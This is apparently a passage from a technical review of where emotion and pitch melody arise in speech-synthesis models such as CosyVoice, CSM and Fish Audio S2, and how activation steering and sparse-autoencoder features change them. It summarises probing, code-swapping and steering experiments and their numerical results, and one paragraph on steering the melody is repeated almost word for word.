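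Other systems take the emotion from a different part of the reference. *Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech* (Brito and Candido Junior, 2026) studies Qwen3-TTS, whose backbone receives both the recording's tokens and a speaker embedding. When the tokens of an angry recording were combined with the embedding of a neutral one, the speech came out calm. This fits Du and colleagues' observation that a speaker embedding contains more than the speaker's identity. The backbone still receives the emotional cue, but a test that swapped only the reference tokens would have missed that cue. The evidence is preliminary, since Brito and Candido Junior used three pairs of recordings and judged the results by ear.

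### Steering the backbone

To find out where in the backbone to intervene, Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on ten kinds of internal values at each of its 24 layers. The probes classified utterances into five emotions using the hidden state at the last token. In CosyVoice 2, they did best at layers 10 to 17, particularly on the output of the attention operation, which combines information from different positions. In IndexTTS2, they did best at layers 5 to 10.

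The team then added each emotion's steering vector v during generation and restored the state's original length, a step known as renormalisation:

h′ = (h + αv) × |h| / |h + αv|

If h = (3, 4), v = (2.5, 1) and α = 2, the sum h + αv is (8, 6). Its length is 10, twice that of h, so halving it gives (4, 3), which has the same length as h but a different direction. At very high values of α, the direction depends almost entirely on v.

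The team gave the model a neutral recording and steered layers 14 and 17. The classifier emotion2vec estimated the probability that the speech expressed the target emotion. On recordings similar to those used to compute the vectors, the average probability rose from 0.023 without steering to 0.134 at α = 3 and 0.366 at α = 6. A written instruction gave 0.278. The word error rate increased from 4.3% to 5.3% at α = 6.

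Layers where probes detected emotion more accurately tended to be better places to steer, but the correlation was only 0.51. In IndexTTS2, for example, the emotion vector enters at the input, so a probe can easily detect emotion in the early layers, but steering most of those layers had little effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the original emotion vector continuing to influence the later layers.

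These scores come from a classifier, and the listeners in *CoCoEmo* rated only naturalness. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, provide listeners' judgments of emotion for the first version of CosyVoice. Instead of computing a fixed vector, they trained a small matrix W for each emotion at the end of the backbone:

h′ = h + αε · hW

The constant ε is 0.001, and the shift depends on the current state h. The shift comes just before the backbone selects a token, so it can affect the sound only through the tokens.

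*EmoShift* added a layer and trained 10 million parameters, which raised the share of utterances whose emotion emotion2vec classified correctly from 69.7% to 74.3%. Retraining 311 million parameters without the layer left accuracy at 69.7%. Ten listeners rated emotional expressiveness at 3.96 out of 5 with the layer and 3.67 without it. Tripling the layer's strength raised accuracy to 75.9% but also raised the word error rate from 7.9% to 11.6%. At four times the strength, accuracy fell sharply.

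Steering has proved less reliable in a speech-to-speech model. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) tested Moshi, which has one backbone for text and sound. Kuli made the model speak 720 fixed sentences, so any change in emotion had to come from the delivery. Steering toward sadness gave an average sadness score of 0.650, higher than the 0.448 for real sad speech. But steering toward anger produced speech that scored higher for happiness (0.328) than for anger (0.177), and steering toward surprise also produced speech that scored higher for happiness (0.463) than for surprise (0.136). Random vectors of the same size had little effect.

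The backbone does distinguish these emotions. At layer 24, a probe separated anger, happiness and surprise with 68% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. But steering vectors for different emotions are almost as similar as vectors for the same emotion. When Kuli computed the vectors from two separate groups of speakers, the two anger vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, while anger and surprise had 0.60. A probe can use this small difference, whereas a difference of means mostly captures what the emotions share. Removing half of the shared component made anger the strongest emotion when Kuli steered toward it, but the same correction failed for surprise. The pattern was similar when Moshi answered freely, though steering could then also change the words.

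A single vector may therefore be too coarse to control some emotions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) searches a backbone for smaller features that researchers can adjust separately.

### Mixed emotions

People often express more than one emotion at a time. Wang and colleagues give the example "I'm glad you came, but I wish it weren't so late", which a speaker might say with both warmth and irritation. They represent such a mixture as a weighted sum of steering vectors:

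v(mix) = Σ pₑ vₑ

The weights pₑ add up to 1 and come from human judgments of real recordings. If two of three raters hear happiness in a recording and one hears sadness, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. This treats disagreement between raters as evidence of mixed emotions, although the raters may have interpreted a single emotion differently.

The team tested whether steering increased the emotions in the right order, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match. On 772 recordings from CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech, steering CosyVoice 2's backbone at α = 5 scored 0.209. An instruction to speak in a blend of the emotions scored 0.111, and one that specified percentages scored 0.104. Combining the first instruction with steering scored 0.319, but listeners' ratings of naturalness fell from 4.11 to 3.00.

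Steering controls the proportions better than instructions do, but its control is still weak. The emotion that most raters had heard also gained the most in 72.4% of the steered samples, but a much weaker intervention with a rank correlation near zero reached 65.9%.

### When the words suggest another emotion

Someone can say "I'm fine" in a frustrated voice. To study such conflicts between words and voice, Wang and colleagues took 2,164 samples from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. They placed each sample's text and original voice on two scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and measured how far apart the text and voice were. The table shows the average probability of the target emotion for the samples with the least and the most conflict.

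| System and method | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, no emotion control | 0.394 | 0.197 |
| CosyVoice 2, written instruction | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| CosyVoice 2, steering at α = 6 | 0.638 | 0.504 |
| IndexTTS2, no emotion control | 0.377 | 0.318 |
| IndexTTS2, built-in emotion vector | 0.671 | 0.667 |
| IndexTTS2, steering at α = 6 | 0.628 | 0.681 |

Without emotion control, CosyVoice 2 came closer to the target emotion when the words already suggested it, which indicates that the words affect the delivery. When the words strongly conflicted with the target, scores fell by about a third with written instructions and about a fifth with steering. They fell hardly at all with IndexTTS2's built-in vector, possibly because it enters separately from the text and the backbone was trained to use it. In both systems, the backbone can produce an emotion that does not match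 the wording. If the same were true of uncertainty, a model could word an answer firmly and still sound unsure.

### Steering the decoder

Changing the emotion inside the decoder also works. *EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steered the decoder of CosyVoice 2 and two other systems, F5-TTS and E2-TTS. The latter two generate a spectrogram directly from text by flow matching, without a backbone that produces speech tokens, so any emotion has to arise within the flow-matching network.

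The team compared the network's activations for neutral and emotional recordings at each position in the sequence. For each position, they copied the difference across the whole sequence, generated speech, and scored its emotion with emotion2vec. They then combined the 200 most effective differences into a single vector.

With a neutral recording as the reference, steering raised F5-TTS's average emotional similarity from 0.055 to 0.275, but also raised its word error rate from 2.1% to 2.8%. CosyVoice 2 also scored 0.275 when steered, compared with 0.255 when given written instructions. The team had used emotion2vec to select the positions, so a high score from that classifier could be partly circular, but a second model, SenseVoice, gave similar results. When listeners rated how smoothly the emotion grew with α, F5-TTS scored 4.00 out of 5 and CosyVoice 2 scored 3.56.

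The same vectors can also remove an emotion. For a vector s of length 1, Xie and colleagues replace the activation x with

x − β(s · x)s

and then restore its length. The product s · x measures how much of the emotion's direction is present in x. At β = 1, the formula removes that component exactly. The team used β = 2.5, which reverses the component and makes it 1.5 times as large, so their method pushes beyond neutral at the layers they steer.

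F5-TTS builds its spectrogram in 32 steps. Steering only the early steps had little effect, steering the middle and late steps had more, and steering all of them had the most. Steering five layers spread across the network also worked better than steering a group of adjacent layers. The published code applies the steering vector only to the positions of the reference recording, not to those of the new speech. Steering therefore changes the network's internal representation of the recording it imitates, which in turn changes the new speech.

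### Comparing the two sites

*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (Wang, Bailey and Dang, 2026) compared how well probes could identify emotion in CosyVoice 2's language-model backbone and in its acoustic decoder. The probes were trained on some speakers, then tested on new recordings of those speakers and on other speakers. In the backbone, the best accuracy was 0.80 for the training speakers and 0.71 for the others, compared with 0.89 and 0.62 in the decoder. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two groups was 0.08 in the backbone and 0.32 in the decoder.

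The decoder therefore contains a lot of information about emotion, but in a form that depends on the speaker. A probe trained to detect anger in one person's voice might fail on another's. This is plausible because the decoder receives the speaker embedding and the reference spectrogram. The high score of 0.89 does not show that the decoder creates the emotion, since the probe could be detecting emotion already present in the input tokens and recording.

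The researchers also estimated local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the states near a given point vary. They calculated it for all emotions pooled together and subtracted the average for single emotions:

ΔLID = LID(pooled) − average LID(single emotion)

A positive value means that different emotions add their own directions, which should make weighted sums of emotion vectors more meaningful. The average was +0.84 in the backbone and −1.48 in the decoder. Wang, Bailey and Dang therefore expected the backbone to offer better control over emotion mixtures.

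The steering results only partly support this. The figures below come from the fuller set of steering strengths in *CoCoEmo*, where Wang and colleagues steered each network separately and then both together. The strengths can't be compared across networks because they scaled the vectors differently for each.

| Recordings | Steered network | α | Target emotion probability | Rank correlation | Speaker similarity | Word error rate |
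|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | None | – | 0.065 | – | 0.871 | 1.07% |
| CREMA-D | Backbone | 5.0 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.870 | 0.78% |
| CREMA-D | Decoder | 2.0 | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.807 | 0.79% |
| CREMA-D | Both | 1.5 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.832 | 1.32% |
| IEMOCAP | None | – | 0.197 | – | 0.888 | 6.70% |
| IEMOCAP | Backbone | 5.0 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.890 | 6.27% |
| IEMOCAP | Decoder | 1.5 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.869 | 6.33% |
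| IEMOCAP | Both | 1.5 | 0.266 | 0.246 | 0.869 | 6.93% |
| IEMOCAP | Both | 2.5 | 0.300 | 0.081 | 0.801 | 20.93% |

The backbone's clearest advantage is that steering it preserves the speaker's voice. On CREMA-D, speaker similarity stayed at 0.870 with backbone steering but dropped to 0.807 with decoder steering. The advantage in mixing emotions is much smaller, and on IEMOCAP it disappears at the decoder's best setting. Wang, Bailey and Dang report that the backbone did better on both collections, but their comparison includes only decoder strengths of 1 and 2.

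Steering both networks made the target emotions stronger but did not reliably improve their proportions. On CREMA-D, the rank correlation was lower than when steering the backbone alone. On IEMOCAP, it was higher at α = 1.5 but fell sharply at α = 2.5, where about a fifth of the words became unrecognisable.

Wang, Bailey and Dang suggest that the interventions interfere with each other. They computed the decoder's vectors from ordinary runs, but a steered backbone sends the decoder different tokens, which those vectors may not fit. Steering the decoder also disturbs the speaker's voice. These explanations are untested. The comparison favored the single interventions, because both networks received the same α, between 0.5 and 2.5, although the backbone alone had needed 3 to 5. Using a different strength for each network might work better.

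### Where emotion arises and where it can be changed

The success of decoder steering is consistent with the finding that CosyVoice 2's backbone has more influence over pitch and energy. A steering vector can push the decoder into states that its ordinary inputs would never produce, so the experiment shows that the decoder can make a neutral sentence sound angry, but not that it does so when a user asks for anger. The same limit applies to steering the backbone.

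Swapping the inputs is closer to ordinary use because each network still computes its own response to a real recording. To measure each network's normal contribution, researchers could give both networks an angry recording, then switch one network at a time to a neutral recording and ask listeners how much of the anger had disappeared. Wang and colleagues performed nearly the same swaps, but they measured the difference between contours rather than how much anger listeners heard.

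The answer also depends on the design. F5-TTS has no separate backbone to set the emotion, and Qwen3-TTS seems to take the emotion from the speaker embedding. Systems that generate several codes for each audio frame also have a depth model, which could contribute to the intonation.

Where the emotion is set matters for a voice assistant built on CosyVoice 2, such as the one by Ao and colleagues, because the Thinker's hidden states enter the backbone but not the decoder. If those states contain a trace of doubt about the answer, it can reach the listener only by changing which speech tokens the backbone chooses.

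## Which part of a speech frame carries the pitch melody

In CosyVoice 2, the acoustic decoder receives speech tokens but not the backbone's hidden states. If the backbone has determined a melody, the tokens must carry it, or the decoder must predict it again from them. In CSM and Fish Audio S2, the depth model receives both the backbone's hidden state and the first code of each frame, and either input could determine whether "It's Paris" ends with a fall or a rise. In October 2026, Vigneaux and Cole of Northwestern University tested the two inputs separately.

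### How the two systems build a frame

For each frame t, the backbone computes a hidden state hₜ from the text, sample recordings of the desired voice and all earlier frames. The probability of a frame is the probability of its first code, q₀, given hₜ, multiplied by the probability of each later code given hₜ and the codes before it.

After each frame, the system adds together the vectors for all of the frame's codes and feeds the sum back into the backbone, so the next hidden state can reflect the pitch of the voice so far. The depth model keeps no such record. *VoxServe* (2026), a paper on software for running speech models, reports that CSM and Qwen3-TTS both clear the depth model's memory at every frame. Vigneaux and Cole confirmed that S2's depth model also uses nothing from earlier frames. The later codes of a frame therefore depend only on hₜ and q₀, apart from random variation. Since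 the depth model does not receive the text as input, a question mark can influence those codes only through hₜ or q₀.

The first code, q₀, has far less room for this information than the hidden state. In CSM it takes one of 2,048 values, or 11 bits. Developers still expected it to convey some of the melody. They call it the "semantic" code because they train it to predict the internal representations of a separate network that has learned general features of speech. Fish Audio (2026), in its technical report on S2, argues that this training lets the backbone plan "coarse prosodic structure" along with the words. Iribe and Kumar (2025), in *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, the company Sesame's account of CSM, also describe semantic codes as capturing high-level information about both words and prosody, but warn that it is hard to make such codes capture prosody fully.

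### Melody in the codes of human recordings

Earlier in the year, Vigneaux and Cole had looked for melody in the codes of human speech (*Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, 2026). A nuclear tune is the melody that runs from the stressed syllable of the last accented word to the end of the phrase. Linguists describe it with three tones, one on the stressed syllable and two at the end. Each tone is high or low, which gives eight tunes. High-low-low is the standard fall of a statement, and low-high-high is the standard rise of a question. When people imitate all eight, the tunes fall into only five clearly distinct groups.

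The researchers passed 4,656 recordings, nearly all of them such imitations, through Mimi, the codec that CSM uses. They trained linear probes on the vectors for the final word. At best, the probes identified the right tune out of eight 31% of the time and the right group out of five 45% of the time. They were much better at telling rising tunes from falling ones, with 74% to 89% accuracy. In every task, q₁ gave better results than the "semantic" q₀, though q₀ also contained some information about the tune.

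One reason may be the network that q₀ learns to imitate, which for Mimi is WavLM. Vigneaux and Cole point out that the benchmark behind WavLM's reputation has only one task that involves prosody, emotion recognition. Scores on that task closely follow scores on speaker recognition, so the benchmark does not measure how well a model represents melody independently of the speaker.

Other studies suggest that q₀ mainly represents speech sounds. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared words in four codecs, including Mimi. Words that sound alike, such as "accept" and "except", had more similar vectors than synonyms such as "big" and "large". *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* found that, in recordings of two English sentences, a typical first code coincided with one speech sound 89% of the time. However, each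 sound had about six different codes, which seem to reflect the neighboring sounds in the word.

In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) tested pitch directly by changing the pitch of the last syllable of "He arrived on time" in steps of 10 Hz. A classifier given the first eight codes of each frame identified the exact pitch, out of about 40 possible values, in 15.5% of cases. This is better than chance, but the test is harsh because an error of 10 Hz counts the same as one of 200 Hz. When the team replaced every q₀ with an arbitrary number, the recording still sounded very similar.

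Different aspects of delivery also depend on different numbers of codes. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt speech from only the first few codes of each frame and checked whether automatic classifiers still gave it the same labels. On average across 17 codecs, keeping the same label took the fewest codes for the speaker's sex, more for emotion, and still more for voice quality. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) reports that pitch, words and speaker identity remain entangled even in codecs designed to separate them.

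These studies examine how codecs represent existing recordings. In a generator, q₀ could still determine the melody, because the depth model receives q₀ as input before it generates any of the later codes.

### Swapping the hidden state and the first code

For the October experiment, Vigneaux and Cole made both systems say "He modeled Harmony", "She remained with Madelyn" and "They honored Melanie" in ten voices. They generated each sentence in each voice three times with a full stop and three times with a question mark, which gave 90 matched pairs per system. The sample recordings for each voice included all eight tunes in random order, so the recordings did not favor a rise or a fall.

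The researchers measured pitch on the ERB scale, where equal distances sound like roughly equal pitch movements in high and low voices:

E(f) = 21.4 log₁₀(1 + f / 228.8)

Here f is F0 in hertz. A rise from 200 to 250 Hz is about 1.0 ERB, and so is a rise from 120 to 161 Hz in a deeper voice. A recording counted as rising if the last fifth of its final word was more than 0.38 ERB higher in pitch than the first fifth. The threshold is above zero because the models' statements tended to end flat instead of falling. By this measure, 93% of CSM's questions and 98% of S2's ended in a rise, compared with 17% of each system's statements.

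In one test, the researchers exchanged codes between the two finished recordings of a pair. Swapping all the codes except q₀ moved the melody of the final word 0.99 of the way to the other condition in CSM and 0.91 in S2. Swapping only q₀ moved it 0.00 in CSM and 0.09 in S2. In CSM, q₀ has little direct effect on the sound because Mimi's later codes describe the whole frame, not just what q₀ leaves over. Swapping q₀ changed the spectrogram of the final word by an average of 1.7 decibels, compared with 11.3 for the other codes. The test therefore doesn't rule out that q₀ shapes CSM's melody indirectly during generation, by affecting which later codes the depth model draws.

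Vigneaux and Cole therefore ran the depth model again on each frame of the final word, taking hₜ, q₀ or both from the other recording. The table shows how far the melody moved, averaged over three measures.

| Hidden state from | First code from | CSM | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recording | Same recording | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Other recording | Same recording | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Same recording | Other recording | 0.01 | 0.11 |
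| Other recording | Other recording | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In both systems, 90% of the statements ended in a rise when given the hidden states of the matching question. When given only the question's first codes, 20% and 23% did, close to the original 17%. In the first row, a control for random variation, running the depth model again on its own inputs changed at least 95% of the later codes but not the average melody.

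S2's first code seems to have a small effect, since every individual measurement lay between 0.06 and 0.18. Part of the gap between 0.91 and 1 may also come from a timing error, because the window for S2's final word usually ended one frame early.

The first code matters more for the words. In another test on CSM, the researchers combined the hidden states of one sentence with the first codes of another, which usually produced garbled speech. With the hidden states for "Harmony" and the first codes for "Melanie", for example, a speech recogniser would rarely detect either name. When both inputs came from the other sentence, it detected that sentence's name in 76% of cases. The depth model needs both hₜ and q₀ to produce the right word, but can get the melody from hₜ alone. The models acquired this division in training. The design doesn't require it, since q₀ can influence every later code.

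This result is surprising for a code called "semantic". Listeners use the melody to tell whether "They honored Melanie" is a statement or a question, and q₀ carries almost none of that difference in meaning.

The swaps also show that the depth model makes little or no use of the trace of the tune that a probe can find in q₀. The more informative q₁ does affect the melody. In finished recordings, swapping q₁ alone moved the melody 0.23 of the way in CSM and 0.71 in S2, where the information is spread over fewer codes. Swapping q₁ through q₃ together in CSM moved it about three quarters of the way.

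Probes on generated speech were less consistent. Across CSM's ten voices, a probe on the hidden state classified questions and statements with 86% accuracy, but a probe on q₁ reached only 53%. In an earlier set with a single voice, the q₁ probe had reached 84%. A code can therefore carry the melody in a form that a linear probe cannot decode across voices.

The experiment doesn't show where in the backbone the melody arises, or how far ahead the backbone determines it. The hidden states for a question come from a run in which the pitch was already rising, and the backbone receives that audio as input, so they may partly reflect the rise so far as well as the rise to come. At the start of the final word, a probe on the hidden state could barely distinguish the two conditions, with 56% accuracy in CSM and 55% in S2. The low accuracy is consistent with a melody that takes shape late, but the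 two conditions also sound alike at that point and differ only toward the end of the word.

### Asking for a rise

A user of S2 can put style tags in square brackets into the text. Vigneaux and Cole tried 18 of them, including [very uncertain], [doubtful], [questioning], [surprised] and [asking a question], on the same three sentences and ten voices. None of the tags made a final rise more likely, although rising pitch is one way people signal doubt. Compared with the same sentences without a tag, the average change in the final word's pitch was between −0.38 and 0.00 ERB, while a question mark raised it by 2.09 ERB. Only 48 of the 540 tagged recordings (9%) ended in a rise, compared with 4 of the 30 untagged ones (13%).

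The full stop might have overridden the tags, so the researchers repeated the test without final punctuation. More of the tagged recordings rose in pitch, 102 out of 540, but no tag had a reliable effect. The data rule out an effect as large as the question mark's, but a small effect is still possible.

Fish Audio reports much better results for its tags. In its English tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged that 88.1% of them produced the requested effect in the right place. But most tags in that test name audible events or ways of speaking, such as a laugh, an intake of breath or a whisper, whereas a rising melody depends on the pitch of the final word. Gemini also agreed with human annotators on only 76.2% of the clips in a check. S2 may well respond to [very uncertain] by changing speed, loudness or voice quality, none of which Vigneaux and Cole measured in the tag experiment.

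Demonstrations worked better than tags. When the sample recordings all had a rising tune, S2's final words ended 1.19 ERB higher, relative to their start, than when the samples all had a falling tune, a little over half the effect of a question mark. In CSM, which the researchers tested in one voice, the difference was 0.90 ERB, about a third of the effect of punctuation. Introductory phrases had no clear effect. People tend to speak differently after "As you know," than after "Guess what:", but the two kinds of phrase changed the melody by only about 0.10 ERB in either system.

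### Steering the melody

Since the hidden state carries the melody, changing it directly should change the melody too. Vigneaux and Cole computed a steering vector, w, by subtracting the backbone's average state for statements from its average state for questions. They added or subtracted four times w, then ran the depth model again. On average, the melody moved 0.74 of the way to the other condition in CSM and 0.76 in S2. Individual results varied a lot, and only 39% of CSM's statements ended up rising.

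They measured strength in gaps, where one gap is the length of w. After adding or subtracting four gaps, they ran the depth model again. On average, the melody moved 0.74 of the way to the other condition in CSM and 0.76 in S2, but individual results varied a lot. Only 39% of CSM's statements ended up rising.

A probe's direction was almost useless for steering. The probe told questions from statements with at least 83% accuracy in CSM and 90% in S2, but a push of the same size along its direction moved the melody only 5% of the way in CSM and 14% in S2. In CSM, the probe's direction and w had a cosine similarity of about 0.66, so a push of four gaps along the probe's direction included a push of 4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6 gaps along w. That part alone would have moved the melody about halfway. The remaining part, at right angles to w, did almost nothing alone, but adding it to the first part cancelled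 most of the first part's effect. The researchers have no explanation for this.

The vector w might represent only the question mark, which the depth model would then turn into a rise. To check, the researchers fed human recordings of the eight tunes into the backbone, with transcripts that had no punctuation. They subtracted the average state for high-low-low from the average for low-high-high. The new vector had a cosine similarity with w of 0.66 in CSM and 0.44 in S2. When they shuffled the tune labels 200 times, 95% of the similarities were at most 0.31 in CSM and 0.19 in S2. So the backbone's state after reading a question mark partly resembles its state while processing a human voice with a rising melody.

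The vectors from human speech also steered more cleanly. The researchers added them during generation, from the start of the final word, so that the backbone could adapt the following frames and the word's length. They chose the strength that brought pitch and voice quality closest to the model's ordinary questions or statements. This was 2.5 gaps for a rise and 1.5 for a fall. A recording counted as "flipped" if it crossed the 0.38 ERB threshold.

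| Push | System | Flipped | Closest to the intended human tune | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward a rise | CSM | 56% | 11% | High plateau (57%) |
| Toward a rise | S2 | 72% | 1% | High plateau (87%) |
| Toward a fall | CSM | 56% | 2% | Mixed ending (45%) |
| Toward a fall | S2 | 57% | 0% | Mixed ending (47%) |

When the researchers regenerated the statements with new random draws and no steering, 20% crossed the threshold in CSM and 15% in S2. For questions, the rates were 7% and 3%. Steering clearly exceeded these rates, and it worked about as well on speakers whose recordings the researchers had not used to compute the vector.

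The flips rarely produced the intended tune. A vector meant to give the low-high-high rise of a question usually gave a high plateau, in which the pitch starts high and stays there. Both systems use this shape for about a third of their ordinary questions. Pushing toward high-low-low mostly gave a low, fairly flat melody or an ending that neither clearly falls nor rises. The method controls the general direction of the ending much better than the accent on the stressed syllable. In S2, a strong push along a vector for the accent alone flipped up to 74% of the questions by changing how they ended, so the accent and the ending may not be separate in that system.

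Pushing toward a fall also harms the voice. The researchers measured the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which drops as a voice becomes hoarse or breathy. When they edited the states of finished recordings with w, questions pushed to the pitch of statements had a ratio of 9.4 decibels in CSM, compared with 15.3 for ordinary statements. Rerunning the depth model alone accounted for about 2 decibels of this loss. Steering during generation with the vectors from human speech reduced the loss to about 1.5 decibels in CSM and 2 in S2. At 2.5 gaps, about 80% of the questions flipped in both systems, but the ratio was 4 to 5 decibels lower than for ordinary statements.

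At the chosen strengths, an automatic predictor of naturalness rated the steered speech within 0.2 points of the models' ordinary speech on a five-point scale. Vigneaux and Cole did not run a listening test, so it is unknown whether people would find the voice natural or hear a steered statement as a question.

In a pilot, they also tried to produce a tune that no punctuation mark indicates. They steered 43 of CSM's low, flat statements toward high-low-high, a fall followed by a rise. None had this shape beforehand, and with steering at 2.5 gaps, 26% were closest to it. At 3.5 gaps the share dropped to 2%, and most recordings moved to yet another tune.

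These results come from three short English sentences, and the human recordings behind the vectors are imitations made in an experiment, not conversation. Spontaneous speech uses melody in more varied ways. In tone languages such as Mandarin, the codes also need pitch to distinguish words, so q₀ might contribute more there. Moshi, which composes its own answers, also passes a hidden state from a backbone to a depth model, but Vigneaux and Cole did not test it. Its depth model also receives the current text token, so punctuation can reach it directly, which is not possible in CSM or S2.

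## Which layers and features of the backbone control laughter, rate and emotion

In CSM and S2, the hidden state that leaves the backbone already carries the melody, but Vigneaux and Cole did not trace it to particular layers. Ordinary steering vectors give only a coarse view inside the backbone. For example, Kuli's vectors for anger and surprise mostly captured what the two emotions share. In 2026, three teams tried other methods on text-to-speech systems. Two used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into smaller parts, and the third searched layer by layer for where speaking rate can be changed.

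### Taking a hidden state apart

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of another network, whose own weights stay fixed. It learns a long list of directions, known as features, and approximates each hidden state as a sum of only a few of them. The encoder works out how strongly each feature is present:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here h is the hidden state, W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and σ sets all but the strongest entries of z to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state:

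ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something specific, such as a speech sound or a laugh, though nothing guarantees this.

To steer the model, researchers change z before decoding it. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the edit

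z′ = z + α · s ⊙ Z̄

where α is the strength, s is +1 or −1 for the chosen features and 0 for all others, Z̄ holds a typical scale for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder turns z′ into a new hidden state, which replaces the original.

Suppose there are three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder can activate only one of them, and the biases are zero. The hidden state (3, 4) is five times the third direction, so z = (0, 0, 5). If the first feature has a scale of 1.5 and α = 2, the edit gives z′ = (3, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 3 · (1, 0) + 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4). The edit has moved the state by (3, 0), along the first feature's direction. Steering one feature is therefore much like adding a steering vector, except that the autoencoder learns the direction from patterns that recur across millions of hidden states, without anyone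 first sorting the recordings into two groups.

### The features of CosyVoice 3

Koriagin and colleagues applied this method to CosyVoice 3, the successor to CosyVoice 2. They trained autoencoders at several layers of its backbone on about 250 million tokens. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time.

The backbone reads text and writes speech tokens in a single sequence, so a feature can respond to either. For each feature, the team found the 20 positions where it was most active. They classed the feature as speech if at least 80% of these positions held speech tokens, as text if at most 20% did, and as mixed otherwise.

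Mixed features peaked at 47.3% of the total at layer 12 and fell to 4.1% by layer 20. Speech features dominated layers 16 to 20, making up 76.1% at layer 16 and 74.3% at layer 20. This fits a backbone that combines text and sound in its middle layers and then determines the upcoming speech. But at the last layer, 23, 83.1% were text features, which is odd for a network that has to output speech tokens. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the final state returns to a form closer to text. They also note that their sequences for this layer were much shorter and consisted largely of text positions, so the sample may partly explain the reversal.

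The team says the backbone has 28 layers in one place and 24 in another. The backbone is a version of the text model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers according to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 28. Layer 12 is therefore about halfway through the backbone, and layer 20 is more than four fifths of the way through.

The team showed Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro the strongest examples of each feature and asked for a one-sentence label of what the feature stands for. For speech features, the examples were one-second clips. Gemini then rated how well other examples fitted each label, with examples of unrelated features mixed in. At layer 20, the AUROC (here the chance that a genuine example gets a higher rating than an unrelated one) was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for speech features and 0.558 for mixed ones. Chance is 0.5, so many of the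 speech labels describe their features poorly. The true figures could be even lower, because Gemini both wrote and tested the labels, and a mistake it makes consistently would count as a success. The text labels show that features can be very specific. One feature responds to the letters "ang" in "angry" rather than to the emotion, so it also responds to "hanging".

Koriagin and colleagues then steered three features at layer 20, using 40 voices and 10 texts.

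| Feature | Measure | No steering | Negative α | Positive α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14834, laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | – | 0.791 (α = 60) |
| 11402, speaker's sex | Probability of a male voice | 0.629 | 0.944 (α = −50) | 0.063 (α = 50) |
| 3024, speaking rate | Voiced duration | 3.96 s | 10.57 s (α = −50) | 2.75 s (α = 50) |

The effects are large. At its slowest, the voice took about 2.7 times as long to say the same text. However, besides turning up one feature, the edit discards part of the original state, because it replaces that state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. At layer 20, the autoencoder captured only 82% of the variation in the states, the lowest share of any layer.

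It is also unclear which states the team changed. They write in the main text that they left the states at the reference recording's tokens unchanged, but in the appendix that they edited those too. If they edited them, the backbone may have generated laughter because it was imitating a speaker who seemed to be laughing.

### Six features for each emotion

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* applies a sparse autoencoder to IndexTTS2, where a separate recording sets the emotion. The researchers generated 56,000 recordings by combining 400 sentences with 20 voices and 7 emotions. They trained the autoencoder, which has 4,096 features with 32 active at a time, on the hidden states at layer 16.

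The features for each emotion were found by having the system read bland sentences such as "The package was delivered this morning" with an emotional reference and again with a neutral one. A feature's score is the share of emotional readings in which it is active at least once, minus the same share for neutral readings. The top six features for anger all scored 1, meaning they were active in every angry reading and in no neutral one. The top six for anger, happiness and sadness did not overlap. But the score compares each emotion only with neutral speech, so a feature for anger might also be active in fearful speech.

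The researchers then increased all six features together. They compared the result with an ordinary difference-of-means vector and with six random features.

| Measure | Six chosen features | Difference of means | Six random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real anger | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.892 |
| Similarity to real happiness | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Similarity to real sadness | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
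| Listeners' rating of the emotion (0 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.10 | 1.82 |
| Listeners' rating of naturalness (0 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.22 |

The chosen features did barely better than the ordinary vector. Even random features scored close to them on the automatic measure, but the 20 listeners clearly heard the difference, so small gaps in that measure mean little. The chosen features had a clearer advantage under strong steering, with a word error rate of 0.57%, against 2.86% for the ordinary vector.

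Increasing a single autoencoder feature raised the average F0 from 168 to 191 Hz and made the voice louder, but did not significantly change the duration. Changing one feature was enough to make speech steadily happier, but changing several worked better for anger and sadness. An emotional voice thus seems to be a combination of separate adjustments. Their number depends partly on the autoencoder, since a larger one with 10,240 features split the emotions into more, smaller pieces.

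### Where speaking rate can be changed

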